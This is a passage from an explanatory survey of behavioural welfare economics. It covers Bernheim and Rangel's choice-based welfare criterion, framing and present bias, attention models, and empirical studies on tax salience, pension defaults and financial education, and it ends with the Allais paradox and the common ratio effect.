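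The proof requires that she choose something from every menu and that every finite menu count as evidence. The woman with regret in the previous section shows why the second condition matters. Offered two options at a time, she takes the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over the cash, and the cash over the safe bet. Taken alone, these choices form a cycle. But suppose she takes the safe bet when all three are available. The safe bet and the cash are then unranked, because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. The safe bet still ranks above the long shot, and the long shot above the cash.

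So P* can rank x above y and y above z without ranking x above z, which an ordinary ranking can't do. But P* has no circles, and that is enough to ensure that every finite menu has at least one option with nothing ranked above it. It also prevents an official who makes only the swaps P* supports from ending up back where she started, as the victim of a money pump does.

### Ranking as much as possible without overruling anyone

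Bernheim and Rangel wanted a criterion that never overrules a choice. If a person picks an option from a menu in some frame, no other option on that menu should rank above it. A criterion that ranked nothing would meet this condition but be useless. They prove that P* ranks more pairs of options than any other criterion that meets it.

To prove this, suppose a rival criterion ranks fruit above cake and P* does not. Then in some situation the woman could have had fruit but picked cake, because otherwise P* would rank fruit above cake too. The rival criterion overrules that choice. So a criterion that never overrules a choice can rank one option above another only if P* does too.

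In 2016, Bernheim put the argument differently, asking for a criterion that has no cycles, ranks x above y whenever the person never picks y with x available, and never overrules a choice. P* is the only criterion that meets all three requirements, and the last two are enough to single it out.

If all choices count, no policy can improve on what a person chose. The present-biased smoker would choose on Sunday not to smoke on Monday, but on Monday she smokes. Smoking and not smoking are therefore unranked under P*, so neither a ban nor a lower tobacco tax makes her unambiguously better off by changing whether she smokes that day.

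Bernheim and Rangel extend this result to whole markets. If all choices count and firms maximise their profits, no feasible change to the outcome of a competitive market could make everyone better off as judged by P*. This holds for almost any pattern of consumer behaviour, including every anomaly behavioural economists have found. The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because P* can't be used to show that any purchase was a mistake, so it is unlikely to show that a market made up of purchases is inefficient. Pollution and other ordinary market failures can still make the outcome inefficient.

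### What a price rise costs

Economists often measure welfare in money. Consumer surplus, for example, is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she pays. If the most she would pay depends on the frame, Bernheim and Rangel replace the single figure with a range. In Bernheim's simplest example, the lowest price at which a man would sell his two football tickets varies with the frame, from $50 to $60. Using the tickets therefore improves his welfare by between $50 and $60.

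The same method works for a change in price. Suppose a woman who drinks z cups of coffee a week would pay d(10 − z) dollars for another. The value of d ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, depending on an irrelevant number she has just seen, as in experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. When she shops, d is 1, so she cuts down from eight cups to six if the price rises from $2 to $4.

Bernheim and Rangel's formula for her loss is

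m(d) = (p₁ − p₀)z₁ + ∫ [d(10 − z) − p₀] dz

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new prices, z₁ is the number of cups she still buys, and the integral runs from six cups to eight. The first term is the extra $2 she pays on each of six cups, or $12. The second is the surplus she loses on the two cups she gives up. It comes to $2 when d is 1, which gives the usual single figure of $14. But it is $0.80 when d is 0.8 and $3.20 when d is 1.2, so her loss is somewhere between $12.80 and $15.20.

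If the government gave her more than $15.20 to make up for the price rise, she would be better off in every frame, and if it gave her less than $12.80, she would be worse off in every frame. For amounts in between, whether she is better off depends on the frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this range shrinks to the usual figure as the effect of the frame disappears. Many economists already ignored small anomalies without proof, and this result gives them a reason to do so.

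Changing the frame alone never produces a clear gain or loss. A canteen that moves fruit to eye level may sell more of it, but as long as all choices count, this criterion cannot show that its customers are better off.

### Present bias and the sequence of decisions

Bernheim and Rangel also worked out what P* implies for a person with present bias who correctly foresees her own behaviour. Here the frame is whether she decides all at once or in steps on different days.

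Suppose her β is 0.7, so she gives every future day 70% of the weight she gives today. On Monday, she can have 6 units of pleasure immediately or 10 on Wednesday. If she must make a final choice on Monday, the 10 units on Wednesday are worth 7 to her, so she waits.

Now suppose that if she waits, she gets another choice on Tuesday, between 8 units at once and the 10 on Wednesday. On Tuesday the 10 will again be worth only 7 to her, so she will take the 8. She foresees this on Monday, when Tuesday's 8 is worth 5.6 to her, so she takes the 6 straight away. The 6 and the 10 are therefore unranked, because she chose the 6 here while the 10 was still available and chose the 10 in the other frame.

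In general, one plan ranks above another only if its value is higher even when she discounts it by β again for each further day of delay and the other plan's value includes β only once. By this test, 10 units on Wednesday are worth between 4.9 and 7 units on Monday.

The range widens with the delay. With a much milder daily β of 0.95, a reward a month away is worth anything from 21% to 95% of its full value today. For a reward a year away, the lower end is practically zero. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

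They get a more definite answer by counting only decisions that she makes all at once. For an ordinary lifetime budget, her best plan is then the one she would choose at the first moment. Later selves can't override that plan, because nobody can choose the past, so their choices can't reveal how they would weigh what has already happened. If the first period is short, this is close to Gruber and Köszegi's approach, which sets β to 1. But it depends on ignoring choices that she makes in steps, and it lets the earliest self decide for the later ones, which Rasmusen objected to.

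### A similar relation with a different purpose

Salant and Rubinstein, who developed their model of choice with frames independently, rank x above y if a person picks x from the pair in every frame, whatever she does with larger menus. Their relation agrees with P* about the desserts but can disagree about the jam. If the shopper always takes strawberry jam when her only alternative is to buy nothing, their relation ranks the jam above nothing. P* leaves the two unranked because she buys nothing when there are thirty flavours.

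Using only pairs produces more rankings, but those rankings can be circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. The woman with regret has circular rankings under Salant and Rubinstein's relation, so they work out extra conditions that choices must meet before an economist can describe them by an orderly ranking.

They are also more cautious about what such a ranking means. They consider it a strong assumption that choices show well-being, and they show how an orderly ranking can mislead. Suppose a diner reads a menu from the top, sometimes only the first dish and sometimes the first ten, and picks the dish she likes best of those she has read. One dish then ranks above another only if it comes earlier on the menu and she likes it more. The rule treats her attention and her tastes in the same way, so an economist who sees only the ranking can't tell which is which. P* gives the same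 ranking in this case, so it has the same problem.

### When almost nothing ranks above anything

If people's choices conflict often, P* may rank very few options. Salant and Rubinstein describe a consumer who scores each product by multiplying how much she likes it by the number of advertisements she has seen for it, then buys the one with the highest score. She would buy any product over any other if she saw enough advertisements for it. P* therefore ranks none of the products, even if she likes one a hundred times as much as another.

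Bernheim's general reply is that economists should admit ignorance when the evidence conflicts. He also argues that some policy questions have clear answers even when P* leaves many options unranked. His example is a study he did with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov on American workplace pensions. Raising the default contribution, for instance from nothing to 3% of pay, strongly affects how much workers save. To explain this by the burden of changing the default, an economist would have to suppose that the average worker finds filling in a form extremely burdensome. If the real cause is procrastination or inattention, the true burden could be tiny.

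An economist may be able to choose the best default without first settling which of these is right, because the cost of filling in the form only matters for workers who do fill it in. Suppose one worker acts as if the form costs him $20 and fills it in, while another acts as if it costs her $2,000 and doesn't. An economist who thinks these figures are exaggerated and one who takes them literally will disagree only about the $20 cost, because the second worker never incurs the $2,000. Bernheim and his colleagues found that their conclusions about the best default changed surprisingly little with the frame they used.

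The study shows that P* can be useful even when frames have large effects. But P* worked there because of a particular feature of pension defaults, and that feature is missing in the case of the consumer who responds to advertising.

### The shopper who visits one aisle

P* can also rank two options the wrong way round. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows this with a supermarket example, in which breakfast foods here replace the original letters. A shopper likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes. She visits only the first of two aisles and buys what she likes best there.

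Each aisle holds two products. Cornflakes and oats go in the first aisle whenever the shop has them. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle. Granola goes in the first aisle only if there is still room after the shop has placed everything else.

| In the shop | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Cornflakes, oats | Oats |
| Granola, muesli, oats | Muesli, oats | Muesli |
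| Granola, muesli | Granola, muesli | Granola |
| Muesli, cornflakes | Cornflakes | Cornflakes |

Suppose a shopper prefers muesli to cornflakes, but whenever the shop has cornflakes, the muesli is in the second aisle, where she never sees it. She never buys muesli when cornflakes are available, so P* ranks cornflakes above muesli.

Masatlioglu and colleagues can recover her true preference from the same purchases. They assume that removing a product she hasn't noticed doesn't change which other products she notices. So if removing a product she didn't buy changes what she buys, she must have noticed it and preferred what she originally bought. With all four products in the shop, she buys oats. When the cornflakes sell out, she buys muesli, so she had noticed the cornflakes and preferred oats to them. When the oats sell out as well, she switches from muesli to granola, so she had noticed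 the oats and preferred muesli to them.

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding any choice in which a person was wrong about what was on the menu, as Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge. This removes the false ranking, but it leaves no comparison between muesli and cornflakes, because the shopper never sees them together. An economist would have to put the two boxes side by side and watch which one she takes. The economist would also have to know that she skips the second aisle, which is a fact about how she chooses.

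### Does welfare analysis need a model of choice?

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue that a policy maker who sees inconsistent choices should use a model of how people make them, though they accept that this approach has problems too. Another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples shows what a model can add. A shopper goes down a list and takes the first product that is good enough. Her choice among the good-enough products depends only on their order, so P* can't rank them. Someone who knew her rule, and how much she values each product, would put the ones she values most at the top.

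Bernheim replies that people can agree completely on a model of behaviour and still disagree about welfare. Suppose everyone accepts that a diner gives each dish two scores, rejects any dish whose first score is too low, and orders the remaining dish with the highest second score. One economist thinks the first score measures how much she likes a dish and the second how noticeable it is, so she orders the most noticeable dish that she likes enough. Another reads the scores the other way round, so she orders her favourite among the dishes she notices. A third thinks both scores are tastes and that she is torn between them. All three predict the same orders from every menu.

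Masatlioglu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the shopper has one set of preferences and limited attention. Their assumption rules out some patterns of purchases, so an economist can test it, but passing the test doesn't prove that inattention is the cause. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show in *Limited attention and models of choice* that economists can rewrite many other models of choice as special cases of limited attention, so the same purchases can support different accounts of what the shopper wants.

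So P* can rank options wrongly when people overlook some of them, and a model can do so when it explains their choices incorrectly. Many economists are willing to take the second risk. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) reports that researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to make unwise decisions.

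### Removing choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude some choices when judging welfare. In their example, a man picks x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If he had to read the written part in a dark room, they would trust his choice of x. They would also exclude most choices by young children and by people with severe dementia.

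In Bernheim's 2016 paper, the economist first decides which choices deserve respect and then applies P* to those. Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would have picked another option if she had understood. Norma's choice of the wrong box of fruit meets both conditions. The definition doesn't refer to true preferences, so it avoids the circularity that Bernheim finds in other definitions.

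The economist doesn't need a full theory of the misunderstanding. Suppose a student will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she has passed a physics test. Nobody knows her real chance of passing, and she may want money more if she fails. But she says she has passed 70% of her science tests when the true figure is 90%. Once someone reminds her of the true figure, she will pay up to $80. If no other misunderstanding turns up, the economist ignores the $60 choice and judges her welfare by the $80 one. If she turned down the ticket at $70, her faulty memory cost her $10.

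Bernheim used this approach with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi to test financial education. They compared what people would pay for two kinds of investment. For example, one might be $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and the other $24 paid in 15 days, which is almost the same amount. Suppose a man would pay $15 for the first and $20 for the second. That alone doesn't show which price is wrong. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, there is reason to drop the $15 and keep the $20. He could then lose up to $5 by turning down the first investment at a price between $15 and $20. The lessons taught people a good deal about compound interest but did not make them better off overall. People responded indiscriminately to the motivational part of the teaching.

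### Does this bring back the judgement?

P* never contradicts the choices an economist keeps, but it can contradict the ones they discard. Discarding choices removes conflicts, so it can add rankings to P* but never remove them. An economist who wants a stronger conclusion can therefore get one by discarding more choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking how much the conclusions change when doubtful choices are put back in, which at least lets readers see how much depends on them.

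Deciding what counts as a misunderstanding also takes judgement. Bernheim and Rangel describe American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. Bernheim counts this as a mistake. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till, and they treated the choices made without the tax on the tag as mistaken. Bernheim thinks they did not prove this, because their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, and a tag that includes it may simply make people think harder about giving money to the government.

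But the pedestrian knows the relevant fact too, and in both cases the question is whether people had it in mind when they acted. Bernheim is more confident about the pedestrian because he has other evidence, such as the pedestrian saying afterwards that he wasn't thinking, and how he behaves in similar places when he does look both ways. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how much evidence is enough.

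Still, it is a narrower judgement than the one Bernheim and Rangel set out to avoid. Bernheim lets economists judge what people understand, but not what they really want. An economist can test whether a man misunderstood compound interest, but a smoker's choices can't confirm that her real preferences are the ones she has on Sunday. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) defends the field against Robert Sugden, who would judge policies by the opportunities they give people. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), which Sugden wrote with two co-authors, criticised the search for a rational chooser beneath people's errors.

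The narrower judgement doesn't settle some of the hardest cases. If the smoker understands what a cigarette will do to her equally well on Sunday and on Monday, both choices count, and P* doesn't rank smoking against abstaining. Bernheim makes an exception for addictive drugs, because of the evidence about cues that he and Rangel cited in their work on addiction, but he doesn't extend it to everyone who breaks a plan. On his view, the time limits people set on their own phones would not be enough to show that their scrolling was a mistake.

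## How do economists decide which choices to discount?

Economists can discount one choice only by trusting another. They usually look for people who face the same options under better conditions, such as seeing the full price or knowing more about the product, and treat the difference in choices as a measure of error. Every version of this method relies on an assumption that could be false.

### Putting the tax on the price tag

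American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take the tax into account anyway. For three weeks in 2006, they put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket. Each tag repeated the usual price and showed the total with the 7.375% tax.

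Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6% relative to other products in the shop and to sales in two similar shops. Judging by how sales normally respond to prices, a real price rise of 7.375% would have cut them by about 11.7%. The tags had 65% of that effect, so shoppers must normally respond to only about 35% of the tax. Yet in a survey, the typical shopper correctly said whether the tax applied for seven products out of eight.

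Chetty and colleagues call this an error because they assume that people choose what is best for them when they can see the full price. But Bernheim suggested that the tags may have triggered a dislike of taxes. Chetty and colleagues also say they can't rule out that people were put off simply because 750 tags had suddenly appeared.

Their evidence on beer addresses both worries fairly well. American states charge an excise tax on beer, which is included in the posted price, and most also charge a sales tax at the till. Between 1970 and 2003, an excise tax rise that added 1% to the price cut beer consumption by about 0.87%, while a similar sales tax rise cut it by 0.20%. Sales tax also raises the prices of alternatives to beer, but adjusting for that raises the 0.20% only to 0.33%. The comparison used no new tags, and shoppers don't see the excise tax listed on the shelf, so dislike of taxes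 can't easily explain the difference.

A tax that shoppers overlook can still hurt them. Someone who ignores the tax on shampoo buys as much as before and then has less money for food than she planned. People may also differ widely around the 35% average. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, found the same underreaction among 2,998 online shoppers and showed that such differences increase the welfare loss from a tax. If some people notice all of the tax and others none of it, inattentive shoppers may buy the shampoo while attentive shoppers who value it more do not.

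### Telling people what a light bulb costs to run

A compact fluorescent bulb saved its owner about $5 a year compared with an incandescent one, but in 2010 only 28% of the American household sockets that could hold one had one. People may have disliked the light, or they may have overlooked the electricity bill. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, ran an online experiment to find out. Participants chose between the two kinds of bulb at various prices. A randomly chosen group then received information about energy costs, and everyone chose again.

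Before receiving the information, participants would pay $2.90 more on average for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescent one. The information increased that difference by $2.30 and raised the fluorescent bulb's market share by about 12 percentage points. The best subsidy depends on the mistakes of the people whose choices it would change, which can differ from the average mistake. Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that the best subsidy is about $3.

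They found no case for banning incandescent bulbs on these grounds, because many people still strongly preferred them after reading the information. Suppose the fluorescent bulb costs $3 more. Ann would pay $1 extra for it, but $4 extra if she knew the running costs. A $3 subsidy gets her to buy it, and the $4 of extra value she gets exceeds the $3 of extra cost. Beth knows the running costs and still values the incandescent bulb $5 more. The subsidy doesn't change what she buys, but a ban would cost her $8, because she would pay $3 more for a bulb she values $5 less.

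The method assumes that the information made everyone fully informed and attentive and did nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky call information that does this a "pure nudge" and say that the assumption may be the greatest weakness of their approach. The $2.30 understates participants' error if some of them didn't take the information in, and overstates it if some changed their answers to please the researchers.

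In a second experiment, in a large home improvement shop, information had no detectable effect on what customers bought, and the results made an effect much above 5 percentage points unlikely. Perhaps the shop already told customers enough, or customers were too busy to listen. If the error is that small, the case for a ban is even weaker.

Allcott and Taubinsky also compared their method with Chetty and colleagues' method, which infers the size of the error from changes in total sales. At market prices, that method would have produced an estimate of the bulb buyers' error about half as large as theirs.

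### What pharmacists buy for themselves

In 2013, a pack of 100 Bayer aspirin cost $6.29 at the American pharmacy chain CVS. The shop's own brand, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, cost $1.99. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) used records of more than 77 million shopping trips to see what well-informed people choose. Store brands made up 74% of the average household's headache remedy purchases and 91% of pharmacists' purchases.

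Besides knowing more than other people, pharmacists earn more than average and may get discounts at work. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared households with similar incomes that shopped at the same chain, in the same area and in the same quarter. They also looked at people who no longer worked in their old occupation. Pharmacists and doctors were still about 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand.

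Thrift doesn't seem to explain health workers' choices, since they don't buy cheaper salt and sugar more than other people do. Chefs do, choosing store brands for 77% of such basics, compared with 60% for the average household. Chefs also buy more store-brand headache remedies, so thrift may explain some of the difference in their case. For most food and drink, being a chef cut purchases of national brands by only 2% on average, which suggests people pay extra for those brands because they like them.

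To treat experts' choices as right for everyone, Bronnenberg and colleagues have to assume that experts want the same things as other people and differ only in what they know. They also assume that knowing more doesn't change what a product does for its buyer. That could be false for painkillers, because brands can have a placebo effect. If a woman's headache clears up faster because she trusts Bayer, telling her that the two pills are identical may save her $4 but make her headache last longer.

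### Employees who ignore the default

Unlike price tags and bulb information, pension defaults often don't offer a condition that looks better than the alternative. Until April 1998, one American company enrolled new employees in its pension plan only if they asked, and 49.1% joined. It then enrolled them automatically unless they opted out, and 85.9% joined. Neither rule seems more likely than the other to reveal what people want, and each employee faced only one of them.

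In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) begin with the employees who went against the default. If the people hired before and after the change were alike, about 49.1% of all employees would join under either rule, and the 14.1% who opted out under the new rule would also have stayed out under the old one. The two groups make up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of the people in them want to join (49.1 divided by 63.2).

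The remaining 36.8% join or stay out depending on the default, so their choices don't show what they want. Any figure for the whole company needs an assumption about them.

| Assumption about the 36.8% who follow the default | Share of them who want to join | Share of all employees who want to join |
|---|---|---|
| None of them wants to join | 0% | 49.1% |
| They follow it because too little is at stake to bother | 56.1% | 69.2% |
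| They want what others with similar pay, age, sex and race want | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They want what the other 63.2% want | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| All of them want to join | 100% | 85.9% |

(Goldin and Reck estimated the second and third rows group by group, so the figures don't multiply out exactly.)

Groups that followed the default less often were also keener to join. Goldin and Reck take this as a sign that people who follow the default are less likely to want to join than the rest, which would put the share of all employees who want to join between 49.1% and 77.7%. They also found that employees likely to leave within two years were less keen, which seems sensible because the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years.

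The method assumes that people who would choose the same thing under both rules are choosing correctly. If someone stays out under both because of present bias, the method counts her error as a taste. The method also assumes that nobody joins only when joining takes effort. Without that assumption, the lowest possible share of employees who want to join falls from 49.1% to 35%.

### Pricing the same payment twice

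In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) used the method from the previous section. They asked people to price the same future sum twice, once described as an investment and once as a plain amount. The larger the gap between a participant's two prices, the worse she understands compound interest.

They used this gap to assess two versions of a lesson on compound interest, each in a separate online experiment. One version was only a video, and the other added practice questions with feedback. In each experiment, a comparison group took a lesson on a different topic.

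| | Video only: comparison group → lesson | Video with practice: comparison group → lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions on compound interest answered correctly | 39% → 68% | 37% → 69% |
| Price for a future dollar described as an investment | 59¢ → 73¢ | 60¢ → 75¢ |
| Average gap between the two prices | 24.4¢ → 22.9¢ | 25.7¢ → 18.6¢ |

The lessons worked equally well by the first two measures, but only the version with practice clearly narrowed the gap. The video alone made people value investments more whether or not they had already undervalued them, so it corrected some people's errors and made others' worse.

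Ambuehl and colleagues also tested two cut versions of the video. One kept the stirring passages, including a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest. It raised people's prices as much as the full video, but people learned much less from it. The other kept only the instruction, and it raised test scores about as much as the full video but hardly changed the prices. So neither a better test score nor a change in behaviour in the expected direction shows that people are choosing better.

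The researchers trust the choice people make when they see the plain sum, but that choice probably contains errors too. Participants valued a dollar due in 72 days at only about 70 cents, perhaps because they had present bias or doubted that they would be paid.

This matters less if the other error affects both prices in the same way. Suppose present bias halves what a man will pay for anything he receives later. Both of his prices halve, and so does the gap between them, but a lesson that would have narrowed the gap still does. Ambuehl and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for small payments. Their lesson with practice also raised the price of plain sums by 7 or 8 cents, which suggests that it did more than teach compound interest. The lesson's benefit remained after they corrected for this increase.

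### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Preference purification is the attempt to recover a person's true tastes by removing the effects of error from her choices. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent tastes, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to work out what the agent would have done without the shell. They object that we have no psychological reason to expect such an agent to exist.

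A woman in a canteen might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even after we correct any false beliefs she has about either and give her plenty of time to think, she may still want whichever is at the front, because seeing food makes her want it. She hasn't reasoned badly, so better reasoning won't give her a ranking of cake and fruit that holds regardless of where they are placed. An economist who says she really prefers fruit has assumed she has such a ranking.

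The critique weakens some of the studies more than others. An economist who says that shoppers overlook sales tax has to assume only that a dollar matters to them equally whether they pay it at the till or see it in the shelf price, not that they are consistent about everything. The pension table relies on a much stronger assumption, that people who join or stay out according to the default still have a preference about joining. Goldin and Reck recognise that some readers will reject this assumption, and say those readers should stop at the 77.7% figure, which covers only people whose choice doesn't depend on the default.

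Some philosophers of economics think that purification doesn't need the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On this view, purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent, which avoids the odd psychology of an inner agent who has already worked them out. But the canteen customer could become coherent by always preferring cake or by always preferring fruit, so coherence alone doesn't determine which preference is the purified one.

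According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, approaches to this problem differ mainly in which of two principles they use to infer welfare from behaviour. One principle is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context in which she chooses. The other, consumer sovereignty, is that her own choices determine what is good for her. The two principles conflict in the case of the canteen customer.

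### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden would give up the search for a person's true preferences. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the book as trying to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A contractarian economist looks for rules that people could all agree to because each of them benefits, whereas a utilitarian advises an official who wants to make people as well off as possible. Sugden thinks people can agree on rules that give them more opportunity, because each wants to be able to get whatever she turns out to want, even if that changes from day to day. The canteen customer benefits from having both cake and fruit on offer, and nobody has to find out which she really prefers.

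Thoma (2020) finds Sugden's critique of purification powerful. Sugden's alternative also gives a simple objection to the light bulb ban, which is that the ban removes an option some people want, whether or not anyone is making an error.

A measure that counts only options is less helpful when the options stay the same. The supermarket's new tags didn't change what anyone could buy or what it cost, so the measure would show no benefit from them, though many shoppers would presumably like to know the full price. Some people also want fewer options. Participants in the phone experiment described earlier gave up money to keep limits on their own apps. The offer gave them more options on the day they set the limits and fewer on the following days. To say whether that is an improvement, we would need to decide which day matters more, as we would with the smoker's plans on Sunday and Monday.

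Bernheim can reply that his approach needs no inner agent, because it defines welfare by choice and discards only choices that rest on a misunderstanding. In the compound interest experiment, he can accept the price a man gives when the sum is stated plainly, because the man understood that description better.

This is a good reply when there is a misunderstanding to correct. It doesn't support the estimates for employees who follow the default, because those estimates attribute preferences to people whose choices reveal none. It also doesn't determine whether the canteen should put the cake or the fruit at the front.

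### When nobody knows which choices to trust

A company has to set some pension default, and a government has to set some tobacco tax, even if it is zero. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggest treating one person in different frames as if she were several people. Economists already have ways to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In the simplest version, an official picks the policy x with the highest value of

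W(x) = Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ)

Here θ is a frame, u(x, θ) is the person's welfare judged by her choices in that frame, and ψ(θ) is the weight the official gives the frame. The weight can be the probability that this frame is the one that reveals what is good for her. An official who can't settle on one set of probabilities can judge each policy by the plausible set least favourable to it, and choose the policy that does best.

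Suppose a company can choose between a pension default that suits most employees and an absurd one that everyone will reject. The absurd default makes employees choose their own contributions, which benefits them by an average of $100 each. But they all have to fill in a form, and they act as if that costs them $300. The absurd default is better by $100 per employee if their reluctance is an error and the form really costs them nothing, but worse by $200 if the cost is real.

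An official who is 80% sure that the reluctance is an error would choose the absurd default, because its expected gain is $40. One who thinks the probability could be anywhere from 50% to 80% would consider the 50% case, where the absurd default has an expected loss of $50, and choose the ordinary default. Naik and Reck conclude more generally that extreme defaults can look attractive if we are confident that people's reluctance is an error, but aren't robust to being wrong about it.

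The cautious rate for a tax meant to correct people's errors, such as the cigarette tax that Gruber and Köszegi proposed, lies between the average estimate of the harm people overlook and the worst-case estimate. Naik and Reck also consider which of a present-biased person's successive selves such a tax should serve. An official who gives all of those selves equal weight judges the person's welfare without present bias, whether or not that bias is an error. Naik and Reck apply the same approach to nudges.

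Their model still assumes that some frame reveals what the person should choose, even if nobody can find out which. Infante and colleagues could object to that. The model also assumes that the person's choices are consistent within each frame, which excludes the supermarket shopper who never reaches the second aisle. Economists also can't infer the weights from her choices. Naik and Reck accept this and compare choosing the weights to the judgement economists already make when they decide how much one person's gain should count against another's loss.

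## Are anomalies in risky choice tastes, or noise and confusion?

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether people make errors when they choose between gambles, and recent experiments have reopened the argument. Under expected utility theory, the standard model, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. Many people make pairs of choices that no such calculation can produce. They may have tastes that the model leaves out, misunderstand the gambles, or be inconsistent from one question to the next.

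### Savage changes his mind

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put two questions to the American statistician Leonard Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris. Savage had just presented what became the standard version of expected utility theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, give the questions with the dollar prizes Savage used when he wrote about them:

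- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $500,000. Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Economists call this pair of choices the Allais paradox. If nothing has a utility of 0, choosing Gamble 1 means that

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000)

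and choosing Gamble 4 means the reverse. Savage had broken his own theory.

He then imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100 because, within each pair, both gambles pay the same on them. On the other eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 for sure and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the sure money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

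He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because that seems small next to the price of the car. If the man already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage doesn't explain why the second way of looking at either choice is correct. A 90% chance of winning nothing feels much like an 89% chance, while a 1% chance feels very different from no chance at all. Allais's wording draws attention to the first comparison, and the tickets to the second. Someone else could study the same tickets, switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and be just as consistent. So an economist can tell that the two choices conflict with the theory, but not which one to correct. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage could reasonably correct himself this way, but that his reasoning doesn't show that economists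 can identify other people's errors.

A third person might keep both of her original choices. Drawing ticket 1 would be very disappointing with Gamble 2, because she would expect to win. It would be less disappointing with Gamble 4, where she would expect to lose anyway. If she cares about disappointment, her choices express a taste.

### The common ratio effect

Most later experiments use a related pair of choices from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The first choice is between A, $3,000 for certain, and B, an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is between C, a 25% chance of $3,000, and D, a 20% chance of $4,000. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four. Under expected utility theory, this also divides each option's expected utility by four, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

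In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiment, 80% of people chose A and 65% chose D (Echenique and Tserenjigmid 2026, *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*). Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes it by replacing each probability p with a weight w(p). One common formula is

w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ)

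If σ is 0.7, an 80% chance counts as 68%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. Suppose a woman's utility is 100 for $3,000 and 126 for $4,000. Then A is worth 100 to her and B is worth 85, so she takes the sure money. But C is worth 29 and D is worth 32, so she takes the chance at the bigger prize.

The formula fits her choices but doesn't explain why she gives an 80% chance a weight of 68%. She may value certainty for its own sake, or she may have a poor sense of what 80% means. Kahneman and Tversky leaned towards treating such choices as errors. They wrote that people normally correct these anomalies when they notice them, but often have no chance to notice. They did not explain how people would correct them.

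### Letting people revise their choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly students, a chance to do what Savage did. Participants first saw rules based on six axioms of rational choice. One rule, transitivity, is that if you choose X over Y and Y over Z, you should choose X over Z. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the rule or to make it themselves, with real money at stake. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time and the opposites of those rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

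Participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to break these axioms in earlier experiments. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed each participant every conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. For each one, participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

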